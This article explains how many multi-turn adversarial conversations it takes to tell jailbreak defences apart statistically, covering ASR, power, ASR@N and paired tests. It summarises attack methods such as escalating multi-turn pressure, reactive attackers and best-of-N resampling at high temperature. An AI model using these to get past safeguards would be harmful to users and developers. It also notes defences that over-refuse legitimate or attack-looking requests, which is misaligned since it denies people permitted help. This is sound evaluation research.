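# How many multi-turn adversarial conversations it takes to tell AI safety methods apart

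## What a multi-turn adversarial benchmark is and why its size matters

A multi-turn adversarial benchmark is a collection of conversations designed to lead a language model, over several user messages, into giving an answer its developer does not want. Researchers run the same collection against different systems and count how often each one fails. Developers cite those counts when choosing between safety methods and when reporting that a new model is safer than the previous one.

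An *intent* is the harmful goal behind a conversation, however it is worded, such as obtaining a drug dosage that ought to come from a doctor. A *turn* is one user message, and a *conversation* is the whole sequence of turns aimed at one intent. Researchers call it a *jailbreak* when a conversation gets the model to break its developer's rules. A *defence* is any safety method under comparison, such as extra training, a filter on the model's inputs or outputs, or a change to its internals. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) introduces a defence in which the model, before each reply, reviews the conversation for signs of manipulation, gives it a jailbreak score, and then decides whether to answer, answer with caution or decline.

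A *judge*, sometimes a person but more often a second language model, decides whether a reply counts as harmful. The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of conversations in which the judge finds that the system gave a harmful answer. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) defines it the same way. A lower ASR is better for a defence. Miah and colleagues report an average ASR of 14.5% over seven multi-turn benchmarks, against 31.4% for the strongest rival defence and 74.9% for the same model with no defence. Most comparisons of defences rest on a few numbers like these, and the reader has to decide how far to trust the gaps between them.

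*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, separates tests in which the user's later messages are fixed in advance from tests in which they depend on the model's last answer. In the first kind, a *scripted* conversation, every system receives the same user turns. In the second, a *live* conversation, a person or another model plays the user. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of companion chatbots, uses live conversations. A second model plays a user with a given personality and applies pressure, and the chatbot gets no hint of what the test is about.

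### Why one message is not enough

Most early safety tests sent a single harmful request and looked at a single reply, which takes little compute but misses failures that appear later in a conversation. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, gave three openly available models two harmful requests and had another copy of the same model play a user who kept pressing. A safety classifier labelled 85% to 100% of first replies safe, depending on the model and the request. That range fell to 38% to 61% at the sixth reply and 15% to 44% at the fifty-first. Salmani and Lewis call this a proof of concept, which is fair given that they used two requests and no human checked the classifier. Still, safety fell in all six combinations of model and request, and a test that stopped at the first reply would have missed almost all of that decline.

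Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, ran a more controlled comparison. They wrote each attack so that the same content could go in as one message or as several. The overall success rates were close, 21.0% for the single message and 24.1% for the conversation. But the two formats often succeeded on different items. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as a conversation. On GPT-3.5 the asymmetry ran the other way, and a third of the successes came only from the single message. So neither kind of test can stand in for the other. (The figures for individual models deserve some caution. Gibbs and colleagues labelled 382 examples across eight models, or about 48 each, so a percentage of one model's successes rests on a few dozen cases at most.)

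It is harder to say how much the extra turns add. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that six-turn conversations succeeded up to 44.8 percentage points more often than single messages in the categories of harm where single messages did worst. Part of that gap may come from selection, since MultiBreak keeps conversations that have already succeeded against several models. The gain was smaller when the same team tried 50 new intents. Using two to six turns instead of one raised the success rate from 8.0% to 20.8% on one model and from 14.0% to 16.8% on another. These results also rest on small numbers, since 14.0% of 50 single messages is seven messages.

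Developers now run both kinds of test. Anthropic reported them separately for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and found that the model gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Two months earlier, it had introduced a multi-turn suite on election integrity, on which Claude Opus 5 produced fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. The reliability of such a comparison depends on how many conversations it is based on.

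### From a hundred prompts to ten thousand conversations

The single-turn sets that most of the field still uses are small. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, put the usual size at 100 to 500 harmful prompts. AdvBench, from 2023, has 520; HarmBench has 400, StrongREJECT 313 and JailbreakBench 100. Researchers often run only part of a set, and Beyer and colleagues list published evaluations on 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. They usually do this because attacks require so many model generations. For each prompt, one common automated attack can take up to 60 generations each from the target model, the attacking model and the judge.

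The first multi-turn sets, in 2024, were of a similar size or a few times larger. MHJ had 537 conversations written by human testers, and CoSafe had 1,400, each three turns long. SafeDialBench, in 2025, had 2,037. Song and colleagues attribute the small size of MHJ and SafeDialBench to the difficulty of producing live conversations in bulk, because someone or something has to answer each reply as it comes. Machine-written scripts removed that limit. JMedEthicBench (2026) generated about 50,000 conversations on medical safety in Japanese, and MultiBreak followed in May 2026 with 10,389 on harms of every kind.

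This does not show steady progress towards adequate tests. Red Queen reached 56,000 conversations as early as 2024, but it did so by putting 1,400 harmful intents into 40 templates, so it contains fewer than 56,000 different things to learn about a model. A published set can also be larger than the part of it that is tested. Gibbs and colleagues generated 4,136 harmful prompts but, for lack of time and money, tested and labelled fewer than a tenth of that number. Small sets are also still in use. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026), a paper on a multi-turn defence, measures safety on five sets of between 500 and 1,400 dialogues. CompanionSafe has 1,300 dialogues, though it generates each of them afresh at one, three, five and seven turns, which makes 5,200 conversations for every model tested.

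Song and colleagues argue that the smaller sets give inconsistent results across models, and they offer their own set of 10,000 as the remedy. To judge whether a set needs to be that large, we need to know what goes wrong with a small one.

### Sampling error

An evaluator wants to know how often a defence would fail on all conversations of a certain kind, including those nobody wrote down, but a test set contains only a sample of them. If the same people had written another set in the same way, the number of failures would have been slightly different. This difference, called sampling error, would occur even with the same defence and a perfect judge.

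Beyer and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed on 75 of 150 prompts. The observed rate is 50%, but the standard deviation of that estimate (its typical distance from the true rate) is about 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 58%.

Now suppose a second defence fails on 69 of 150. Its rate of 46% would look like an improvement in a results table, but its interval runs from roughly 38% to 54%. If the two defences had the same true rate, independent tests of this size would still produce a gap of six or more failures, in either direction, about half the time. At these rates, the counts would have to differ by about 17 failures, or 11 percentage points, to be statistically significant by the usual test. So 150 conversations per defence are too few to rank two defences that are a few points apart.

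The range of 42% to 58% is optimistic. Beyer and colleagues note that models choose their words partly at random, which adds noise, and that real users' prompts may not resemble the benchmark's.

A *confidence interval* is a range around the observed rate that allows for sampling error. If someone repeated the whole test many times with fresh conversations and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate.

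The *significance level* is how often an evaluator is willing to report a difference that does not exist, by convention 5%. The evaluator calculates the *p-value*, which is how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, and calls the gap significant if the p-value is below the significance level. Beyer and colleagues did this for a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 250 harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse. According to counts they read off a chart, o1 answered 232 properly and Claude answered 222. The p-value for this 4-point gap is about 0.12, meaning that two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in eight, so the gap is not significant at the 5% level.

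This is a common outcome. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models on 250 prompts each and compared them in pairs. Of the 21 pairs, 14 differed significantly, so a third of the comparisons gave no ranking. The count of 14 may be slightly too high, because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. At a 5% significance level, 21 comparisons between identical models would produce about one false positive on average.

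*Power* concerns the opposite error, missing a real difference. It is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a stated size, and evaluators usually aim for 80%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates power for well-known safety benchmarks, assuming that a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and that an improved version halves this rate. A test would detect the improvement 22.6% of the time with AdvBench's 520 prompts and 18.7% of the time with HarmBench's 400. Kaur works at a security company's research lab, but that does not affect the arithmetic. Under these assumptions, a developer who had halved the harm rate would get no significant result about four times in five. A finding of "no significant difference" from a low-power test is therefore very weak evidence that two defences are equally good, although readers often interpret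 it that way.

### What decides how many are enough

The number of conversations a comparison needs depends on how often the defences fail, how much their failure rates differ, how independent the conversations are of one another, and how good the judge is, so some comparisons may not need thousands.

The failure rate matters because a benchmark records few failures when they are rare. None of the eight benchmarks in Kaur's study had adequate power to detect a halving of the harm rate when that rate was assumed to be 1%, but four did when it was assumed to be 8%.

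The size of the difference matters at least as much. *ShallowDefend* reports a confidence interval with every safety result and describes its conclusions as "resolved unevenly". For one model and one version of the defence, the lead over the best rival was large enough that the two intervals did not overlap on any of the five sets, the smallest of which had 500 dialogues. Smaller differences are harder to detect. Song and colleagues tested two existing defences on the same model and measured an ASR of 18.1% for one and 24.0% for the other. If each rate had come from 150 independent conversations, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. With 1,500 conversations each, it would do so less than once in ten thousand.

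In the longer of their two experiments, Salmani and Lewis ran 2,500 conversations for each model and request, or 15,000 in all, which is more than MultiBreak contains. But these are not 15,000 independent tests, because they all pursue the same two intents. They measure very precisely how three models behave on those two requests, but provide almost no evidence about how the models would behave on a third.

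Beyer and colleagues also examined a second part of the comparison between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which used 313 harmful prompts. An automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a highly significant gap (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers rated 92% and 90% as safe, and the p-value rose to 0.38. A larger set of prompts would not have corrected this, because if a judge is harsher on one system than on another, more conversations only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

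## Stating what is compared and what counts as one trial

An evaluator has to decide which rate to estimate before working out how many conversations a comparison needs. How often a defence fails depends on what the attackers want, how many attempts they get and which replies count as failures. Two teams that settle these points differently can correctly report very different ASRs for the same defence.

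In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an ASR as an estimate of the rate in a wider population, as a medical statistician would treat the survival rate in a drug trial. A *threat model* defines that population in three parts: the success criteria (which replies count as harmful), the distribution of goals (which harmful things attackers ask for, and how often), and the conditions (such as the number of tries, the attacker's access to the system and the model's settings). A real test contains only stand-ins for these, with a list of intents in place of the distribution of goals and a judge in place of the success criteria.

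On this account, two ASRs support a claim about which system is safer if they meet two conditions. First, the population rates behind them must be comparable, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, no matter how many patients it enrolled. Second, each ASR must be a valid measurement of its own population rate. Running more conversations cannot fix a failure to meet either condition, because it only reduces sampling error.

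The list of intents can make a measurement invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 prompts, all meant to request things that the major providers' policies forbid. Some of the prompts about adult content were ordinary questions, such as how subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that answering the ten prompts on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. A defence that lowered the ASR on those ten prompts might just be refusing more legitimate questions.

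A comparison of two defences might define its measure as the share of intents on which a given attacker model gets a reply that a written policy forbids. The intents are drawn equally from ten named categories of harm, and the attacker has one conversation of at most six turns for each intent, with defence A and then with defence B on the same underlying model. Changing any part of this definition can change the rate.

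### Turns, conversations, repeats and campaigns

The *n* in every formula for sampling error is the number of trials, and a trial is one independent chance for the defence to fail. In a single-turn test with one response per prompt, the obvious choice is to count each prompt as one trial. Trials in a multi-turn test can be counted in several ways, and the one that gives the largest *n* is usually wrong.

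MHJ's 537 human-written conversations contain 2,912 prompts, or about five each, so a dataset with thousands of prompts can contain only a few hundred trials. At an ASR of 50%, an evaluator who counted each prompt as a trial would report a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. The margin is about 4.2 points when each conversation counts as one trial.

Turns are poor trials because each message depends on the ones before it, and many only set up a later request. Counting turns can also make two defences look different when they fail in the same share of conversations. Suppose that two defences each fail in 50 of 100 live conversations, and that a conversation ends when the attack succeeds or after ten turns. If every successful attack takes two turns against one defence and eight against the other, the defences fail on 8.3% and 5.6% of turns. The turn at which a defence fails is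 worth reporting, but as a separate measure from whether it fails.

It is harder to decide whether repeated runs count as separate trials. The same conversation can succeed on one run and fail on the next because the model's wording varies. Running it five times gives a better estimate of how often that conversation succeeds, but no information about other subjects. Salmani and Lewis's thousands of runs on two requests have the same limitation. Outcomes from the same conversation also tend to be similar, so five repeats provide less information than five separate conversations, by a factor called the design effect.

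Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes the model and its test results, shows how easily a per-prompt rate can be confused with a per-response rate. According to Kaur's 2026 analysis of the card, Anthropic ran 328 held-out prompts and found four on which the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts (95% confidence interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so it scored 1,640 responses in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones.

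If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the four prompts account for between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. Kaur argues that the rate per response is the rate that matters for deployment, since users receive responses rather than prompts. That is true for a user who asks once, but the rate per prompt is the relevant one for someone willing to ask five times. Either rate would be reasonable to report, but a reader cannot convert one to the other without the missing count of harmful responses.

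In an adaptive campaign, an expert works on a system for hours, trying one approach after another and learning from each reply. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages this way has run one trial, because each message depends on the outcome of the last. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Counting each message as a trial inflates *n* by the length of the campaign, an error that favours the evaluator.

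One trial can still be strong evidence. In Kaur's illustration, with invented rates, a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, so a failed campaign is nine times likelier if the model is acceptable. If prompts from a fixed set drew harmful answers from the unsafe model 0.1% of the time and from the acceptable one 0.05% of the time, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to provide the same evidence. However, a single campaign against each of two defences yields only one success or failure per defence. If the true failure rates are 40% and 30%, that gives almost no evidence about which is better, so the evaluator needs many campaigns or a method that takes fewer resources.

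### Scripted and live conversations

Scripted conversations take fewer resources to run, and they measure how often a defence fails on one fixed set of user messages. Unless the script also fixes the assistant's side, each system's own replies become part of the conversation, so two defences receive the same user messages in increasingly different contexts. Still, if one defence fails on a script and the other does not, differences in the attacker's wording cannot be the reason.

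Scripted conversations are less realistic because the scripted user does not react to the system's replies. If the system refuses at the second turn, the script still sends the third message, which may no longer make sense. A human attacker would rephrase or change the subject. A low scripted ASR can therefore mean that the defence is robust, or only that it disrupts those particular scripts. If a team collected the scripts by keeping the conversations that beat defence A, they are also not a fair test of A against B.

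Live conversations measure how well a defence resists an attacker of a given skill and budget, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. The comparison is looser, however, because the attacker responds to each defence's replies, so two defences face different conversations as soon as their replies differ. An evaluator can give both defences the same intents, attacker model and limits, but not the same wording. When A resists an intent on which B fails, A may be the better defence, or the attacker may have happened to write a weaker third message to A. Running several live conversations per intent against each defence and comparing the success rates intent by intent averages out much of this luck, but the repeats do not count as new intents.

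Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, provide some evidence on how much it helps an attacker to react to the model's replies. They rebuilt five published multi-turn attacks inside one framework. Three plan their messages before the conversation begins, and two write each message after seeing the last reply. Under equal budgets, and counting a success only when three judges agreed, the two reactive attacks succeeded on 67.3% and 59.8% of harmful behaviours against GPT-4o, compared with between 17.6% and 44.7% for the planned attacks. The reactive attacks also had the two highest success rates on each of the other three models.

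This is not a clean test of scripted against live conversations, because the attacks differ in other ways and even the planned ones could revise a message after a refusal, which a replayed script cannot do. Zhang and colleagues did isolate the message-writing component by swapping it between attacks. Replacing the best reactive writer with those of the other attacks lowered the ASR substantially, and they suggest that the ability to use the model's replies may explain the difference.

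Live testing could change the ranking of two defences if one recognises only familiar scripts and the other recognises the harmful goal. The evidence above concerns attacks, so it doesn't show whether this happens. An evaluator who can run only a few live conversations might use scripts for the main comparison and the live conversations to check that the better defence still works when the attacker reacts.

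### How many tries the attacker gets

The number of tries changes an ASR more easily than any other condition in the threat model. ASR@N is the share of intents on which at least one of N tries succeeds, and the ordinary ASR is ASR@1. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. With a 1% chance per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%.

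The number 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized. A paper on a new attack, which only varied the model's text-generation settings, reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for an established method. For each request, the new attack drew 392 responses (eight at each of 49 settings) and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the established method submitted a single response. The paper therefore compared something close to ASR@392 with ASR@1, which is the same problem as comparing two-year survival with three-year survival.

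Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment on 100 requests, with 49 responses to each at every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest *temperatures* (the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is). But the rate of at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. Raising the temperature spread the chance of success across more requests. Many went from practically no chance to a small one, and 49 tries were enough to make at least one success likely.

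The same thing can happen with defences. Suppose defence A fails one time in ten on every intent, while defence B always fails on a tenth of the intents and never on the rest. Both have an ASR@1 of 10%. After ten tries per intent, A has failed on about 65% of intents and B still on 10%. A test with one try per intent cannot distinguish the two, however many intents it includes.

Repetition alone can rival a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 prompts mentioned earlier to Llama 2 7B without any disguise, 50 times each at a high temperature, and found at least one success on 83% of them. The original study had reported 31% for a single try and 88% for the best of 17 attacks with about 50 tries. (The judges were not identical, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable.) In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent the same model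 50 plain requests 100 times each, at a common default setting instead of a high temperature. The judge that had counted no successes after one try now counted 25, while a cruder keyword check counted all 50. Llama 2 is a small and old model, and the size of the jump may well differ on current ones, but repeated tries raise the chance of at least one success against any defence that sometimes fails.

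Measuring ASR@1000 directly is expensive. With 159 intents it takes up to 159,000 attempts for each defence. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER that predicts it from a smaller number. The evaluator runs *n* tries on every intent, say 100, and counts the successes on each. The next step is to fit a Beta distribution to the intents' success probabilities. This is a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. A small α means that many intents have a success probability close to zero. For large N, the share of intents that still resist then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), so the evaluator can start from the measured ASR@n and extrapolate:

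ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

If attacks have succeeded on 60% of intents after 100 tries, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000 tries when α is 0.4 and 75% when α is 0.2. Two defences with the same score at 100 tries can therefore have quite different scores at 1,000.

The spread between intents also makes the simple formula with a single *p* misleading. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values Feng and colleagues used in a simulation, the average chance of success per try is about 9%. If every intent had exactly that chance, attacks would succeed on practically all of them within 100 tries. Under the Beta distribution, they succeed on about 74% within 100 tries and about 89% within 1,000, because the remaining intents are hard.

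Feng and colleagues report that SABER, using 100 tries per request, predicted ASR@1000 with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. (Their introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66, but either is a large improvement.) They warn that the fitted parameters apply only to one combination of attacker, model, judge and set of requests, so a developer cannot reuse them for a new defence. The method also assumes independent tries, so it does not cover an attacker who learns from failure. The extrapolation is also in dispute. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) found that the exponent α drifts upwards as N grows on small open models. If so, a forecast with a fixed α would be too low at very large N.

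Rankings can change with the number of tries. On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that an attack with a lower ASR@1 than another had overtaken it by the fifteenth try. Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna, a small open model, by changing how many attempts each of two attacks got. One attack wraps the request in a fixed template, and the other keeps rewording it. When the template got one response and rewording got five separate searches of up to five rewordings each, the template succeeded on 32% of 50 requests and rewording on 64%. When the template got five responses and rewording got one search of up to five rounds, the template succeeded on 66% and rewording on 16%.

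Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance, and they did not repeat the whole experiment to see how much the figures vary from run to run. The gaps are 16 and 25 requests out of 50, which is more than the choice of requests alone would usually produce. But the experiment changed both the number of responses and the number of starting points, so it does not show which mattered. The reversal concerns attacks, and the study did not find that the overall order of the three models reversed.

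Changing the definition of success doesn't always change the order of the attacks. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) did the opposite of ASR@N and counted an attack as successful only if all ten evaluations came back harmful. This lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single evaluation, but the attacks stayed in the same order, though the evaluation set had only ten prompts. The drop vanished when they removed the randomness from the judge, so it reflects an inconsistent judge more than an inconsistent attack. Even so, two published ASRs can differ by 20 points because one team required a single harmful verdict and the other required ten.

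### Fixing the budget and the baseline

Researchers can avoid unequal budgets by setting the same limits for every attack before the test. Zhang and colleagues ran their five attacks on 159 harmful behaviours in two settings. In the generous setting, each attack kept the configuration from its original paper and could use up to 50 exchanges with the target model. In the restricted setting, every attack was limited to three retries per turn and ten exchanges in total, with no restarts after a failure.

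With a smaller budget on GPT-4o, the success rate of an attack that switches between alternative plans fell from 64.8% to 30.8%. The rate for an attack that restarts with a new strategy when it gets stuck fell from 87.9% to 71.7%. The rate for an attack with one fixed strategy rose from 74.2% to 79.3%, so it overtook the restarting attack, which it had trailed by almost 14 points. Its new lead is 12 behaviours out of 159, which could be chance. The 5-point rise is a little odd, since a smaller budget should not help an attacker. It probably reflects variation between runs or some other difference between the two settings, and it gives a rough idea of the noise in a live test on 159 behaviours.

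The equivalent for defences is to give the attacker the same limits on turns, retries and restarts against each one, and to report those limits. Even then, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, two attacks that use the same number of responses from the target can use very different amounts of computation elsewhere. The right limits depend on the deployment. A company that suspends accounts after a few flagged messages might care most about ASR@5, whereas anyone who publishes a model's weights has to assume that attackers can try as often as they like. If the deployment is uncertain, a curve of ASR against the number of tries is more useful than any single point on it.

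A defence's ASR also needs a baseline. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses the same system's responses without an attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes sending each system 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, first as they stand and then in disguised forms. The *Resilience Gap* is the share of safe responses without the attack minus the share with it. Across eight open-weight systems and eleven attacks, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The benchmark is single-turn, but an evaluator can apply the same design to conversations by sending each intent once as a plain request and once as a multi-turn attack, with the same judge for both.

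The gap separates the effect of the disguise from the system's rate of unsafe answers to plain requests, which a bare ASR combines. If a system gives unsafe answers to 20% of disguised requests and 19% of plain ones, the disguise contributed almost nothing. But a small gap does not make a system safe. A system that goes from 30% unsafe to 32% has a smaller gap than one that goes from 1% to 6%, and most people would still rather deploy the second. An evaluator who reports only the gap leaves out the rates readers need to see this.

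Three of the eight systems had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons, including real robustness, errors by the automated judge, failure to understand the disguised request, and refusal of any request that looks like an attack. A defence that refuses for this last reason could also refuse harmless requests in the same disguise. Adding harmless requests in the same disguises, or harmless conversations with the same structure, would help show whether a defence recognises harm or only the look of an attack.

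## Calculating how many conversations are needed

Once an evaluator has defined the threat model and what counts as a trial, a short formula gives the number of conversations to run. The simplest version assumes that each defence faces its own independent set of conversations, that the judge makes no mistakes and that nobody acts on the results until the test is over. It also requires a guess at the two failure rates.

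In one conversation the attack either succeeds or fails. If the true ASR is *p*, the variance of that outcome (its average squared distance from the mean) is *p*(1 − *p*), and the variance of the observed rate over *n* conversations is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The variance of the gap between two independent rates is the sum of their variances. Its square root is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed gap and the true one:

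SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

At the 5% significance level, an observed gap counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass only half the time, since sampling error makes the observed gap too small as often as too large. Sampling error takes more than 0.84 standard errors off the gap only 20% of the time, so a true gap of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors passes 80% of the time. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

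n per defence = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| ASR of the worse defence | ASR of the better defence | Conversations per defence | Failures to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 385 | 193 and 154 |
| 20% | 15% | 900 | 180 and 135 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 | 320 and 256 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,670 | 47 and 23 |

The gap between the two failure rates has the largest effect on the number of conversations, because the formula squares it. Halving the gap while the rates stay about the same quadruples the number needed. Low failure rates reduce the number a little, since *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks as *p* approaches zero, which is why 2% against 1% takes fewer conversations than 10% against 8%. But two low rates can't be far apart. Detecting a halving of a rare failure requires about 70 failures across the two defences, and the number of conversations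 needed to see that many doubles each time the failure rate halves. Raising the power from 80% to 90% adds about a third to every figure in the table.

When the gap stays fixed, the number of runs needed rises as the base rate approaches 50%. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that keep a memory between sessions, gives sample sizes for a gap of ten points: roughly 80 runs per defence to tell 0% from 10%, 160 for 5% and 15%, 250 for 10% and 20%, and 450 for 50% and 60%. (The formula above gives 71, 137, 196 and 385. The study's figures are higher partly because they assume Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative.) The study's own experiments used 40 runs per condition, which gives only 21% power to tell 0% from 10%. That was enough for their purpose, because on any one model each defence changed the attack's success rate by either at most 2.5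 points or at least 97.5.

An evaluator who already has a test set can use the same formula to calculate the minimum detectable difference. When both ASRs are near 20%, a test with 200 conversations per defence can detect a gap of about 11 points. The detectable gap falls to about 7 points with 537 conversations, the size of MHJ, to 5 with 1,000, and to 1.6 with MultiBreak's 10,389. A smaller true gap can still produce a significant result, but less than 80% of the time.

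### A worked case: two defences on MultiBreak

Song and colleagues compared two defences on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that had an ASR of 62.1% without a defence. NBF-LLM lowered the ASR to 24.0%, and X-Boundary, which adds a fine-tuned component to the model, lowered it to 18.1%. Even a small test would show that both defences work, but it is harder to tell which is better.

If 24.0% and 18.1% are the true rates, the formula gives 746 independent conversations for each defence. With 100 each, the power is about 18%, so the evaluator would miss the difference more than four times in five. With 537 each, the power is about 66%. With all 10,389, the evaluator would almost certainly detect the difference.

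Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. With 100 conversations per defence, the observed gap would have to be at least 11 points to be significant, nearly twice the true gap of 5.9. A team that got a significant result would almost certainly overstate how much better X-Boundary is.

Song and colleagues do not give the number of conversations behind the two rates. They probably did not use the full set, because the undefended rates in the same table differ from those in the paper's main results. With Llama Guard as the judge, Llama-3.1-8B has an ASR of 62.1% in that table and 68.2% in the main results, and GPT-4.1-mini has 71.0% and 74.8%. The lower rates also appear in a comparison with rival attacks, which started from the benchmark's single-turn intents. So the test of the defences may have used one conversation per intent, up to 2,665 in all, or some smaller selection.

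The six-point discrepancy between the sample and the full set would be rare in a random sample of more than about 225 conversations, so either the sample was smaller or Song and colleagues chose the conversations in some other way. The power to detect a difference between the two defences would exceed 99% with 2,665 conversations per defence, but would be about 31% with 200. Without knowing the sample size, a reader can't tell whether their ranking is reliable or close to a guess.

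The figure of 746 also assumes that the observed rates are the true rates. If the true rates were 23% and 19%, the number would rise to about 1,620. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would change the decision, such as the smallest improvement that would justify switching defences. All these numbers are also minimums because several conversations on one intent provide less information than the same number on different intents.

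### Running both defences on the same conversations

Most evaluators run every defence on the same test set, but the formula for independent samples doesn't account for this. Some conversations are hard for any defence, so if each defence gets its own random sample, one may get more of the hard ones by chance. A *paired comparison* avoids this by running both defences on the same conversations and comparing their outcomes on each one.

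In each conversation, the attack can succeed against both defences, neither, only A or only B. Conversations with the same outcome for both defences don't help show which is better. Those with different outcomes are called *discordant pairs*. The gap between the two ASRs is the number of conversations in which only A fails minus the number in which only B fails, divided by *n*. *McNemar's test* uses only the discordant pairs. If the defences were equally good, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour A or B, so the test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be under that assumption.

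If *d* is the share of conversations that are discordant, the required number is approximately

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose NBF-LLM and X-Boundary have different outcomes on 12% of conversations. The comparison then needs about 270 conversations instead of 746. On average, 32 of them would be discordant, with NBF-LLM alone failing on 24 and X-Boundary alone on 8. Each defence still has to run on all 270, because nobody knows in advance which will be discordant.

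The minimum detectable difference therefore depends on which two systems the evaluator compares, as well as on the size of the test. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of AI systems that answer questions about videos, gives an example. One kind of change to the system altered the outcome on only 2.5% to 7.5% of the questions, while another kind altered it on many more. With the same number of questions, a 3.0-point gain from the first kind was better evidence of improvement than a 3.5-point gain from the second.

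The worked case assumes that the two defences differ on 12% of conversations. If their failures were independent, they would differ on about 33%, and pairing would not reduce the number of conversations needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the reduction for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. The paired test needed fewer items than the unpaired formula by a median factor of 2.15, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. In the worked case, the median factor would mean about 350 conversations, the smallest about 560 and the largest about 140. The leaderboard tests capabilities, so the reduction could well be different for safety tests.

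Randomness in the models' wording limits how much pairing can reduce the number of conversations needed. If an attack works half the time on a given conversation, two runs against the same defence have different outcomes half the time. Live conversations limit the reduction further, because the attacker's messages also vary and the evaluator can only pair conversations by the attacker's intent.

A pilot run gives a rough estimate of the discordance rate. If 12 of 100 pilot conversations are discordant, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 6% to 20%, so the worked case could require anywhere from 140 to 450 conversations. Even the upper end of that range is well below 746.

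Pairing helps most when the better defence fails only in conversations where the worse one also fails. The discordance rate then equals the gap between their failure rates, and the formula reduces to about 8 divided by the gap. That gives 80 conversations for 50% against 40%, 160 for 20% against 15%, and 400 for 10% against 8%. For 1% against 0.5% it gives about 1,600, which is a third of the unpaired figure but still far more than most test sets contain. That number can't fall much further, because an exact McNemar's test can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six discordant pairs, even if they all point the same way, and at these rates a discordant pair turns up on average only once in 200 conversations.

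Pairing also complicates Beyer and colleagues' comparison of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found no significant difference on 250 harmless requests (p ≈ 0.12). Both models date from 2024, so the comparison is now useful only as an example of method. With independent samples, a test of this size has about 34% power at the observed rates, and reaching 80% power would take about 816 requests per model. Beyer and colleagues' test also assumed independence, but both models answered the same requests.

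The totals, 28 mishandled requests for Claude and 18 for o1, are consistent with different results on the exact paired test. If Claude alone had mishandled 15 requests and o1 alone 5, p would be 0.04. If the models had failed on entirely different requests, p would be 0.18. As Beyer and colleagues acknowledge, the original claim that o1 improved on existing models did not depend on this test, because OpenAI also had results from larger internal sets.

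### Ranking many defences and testing many categories

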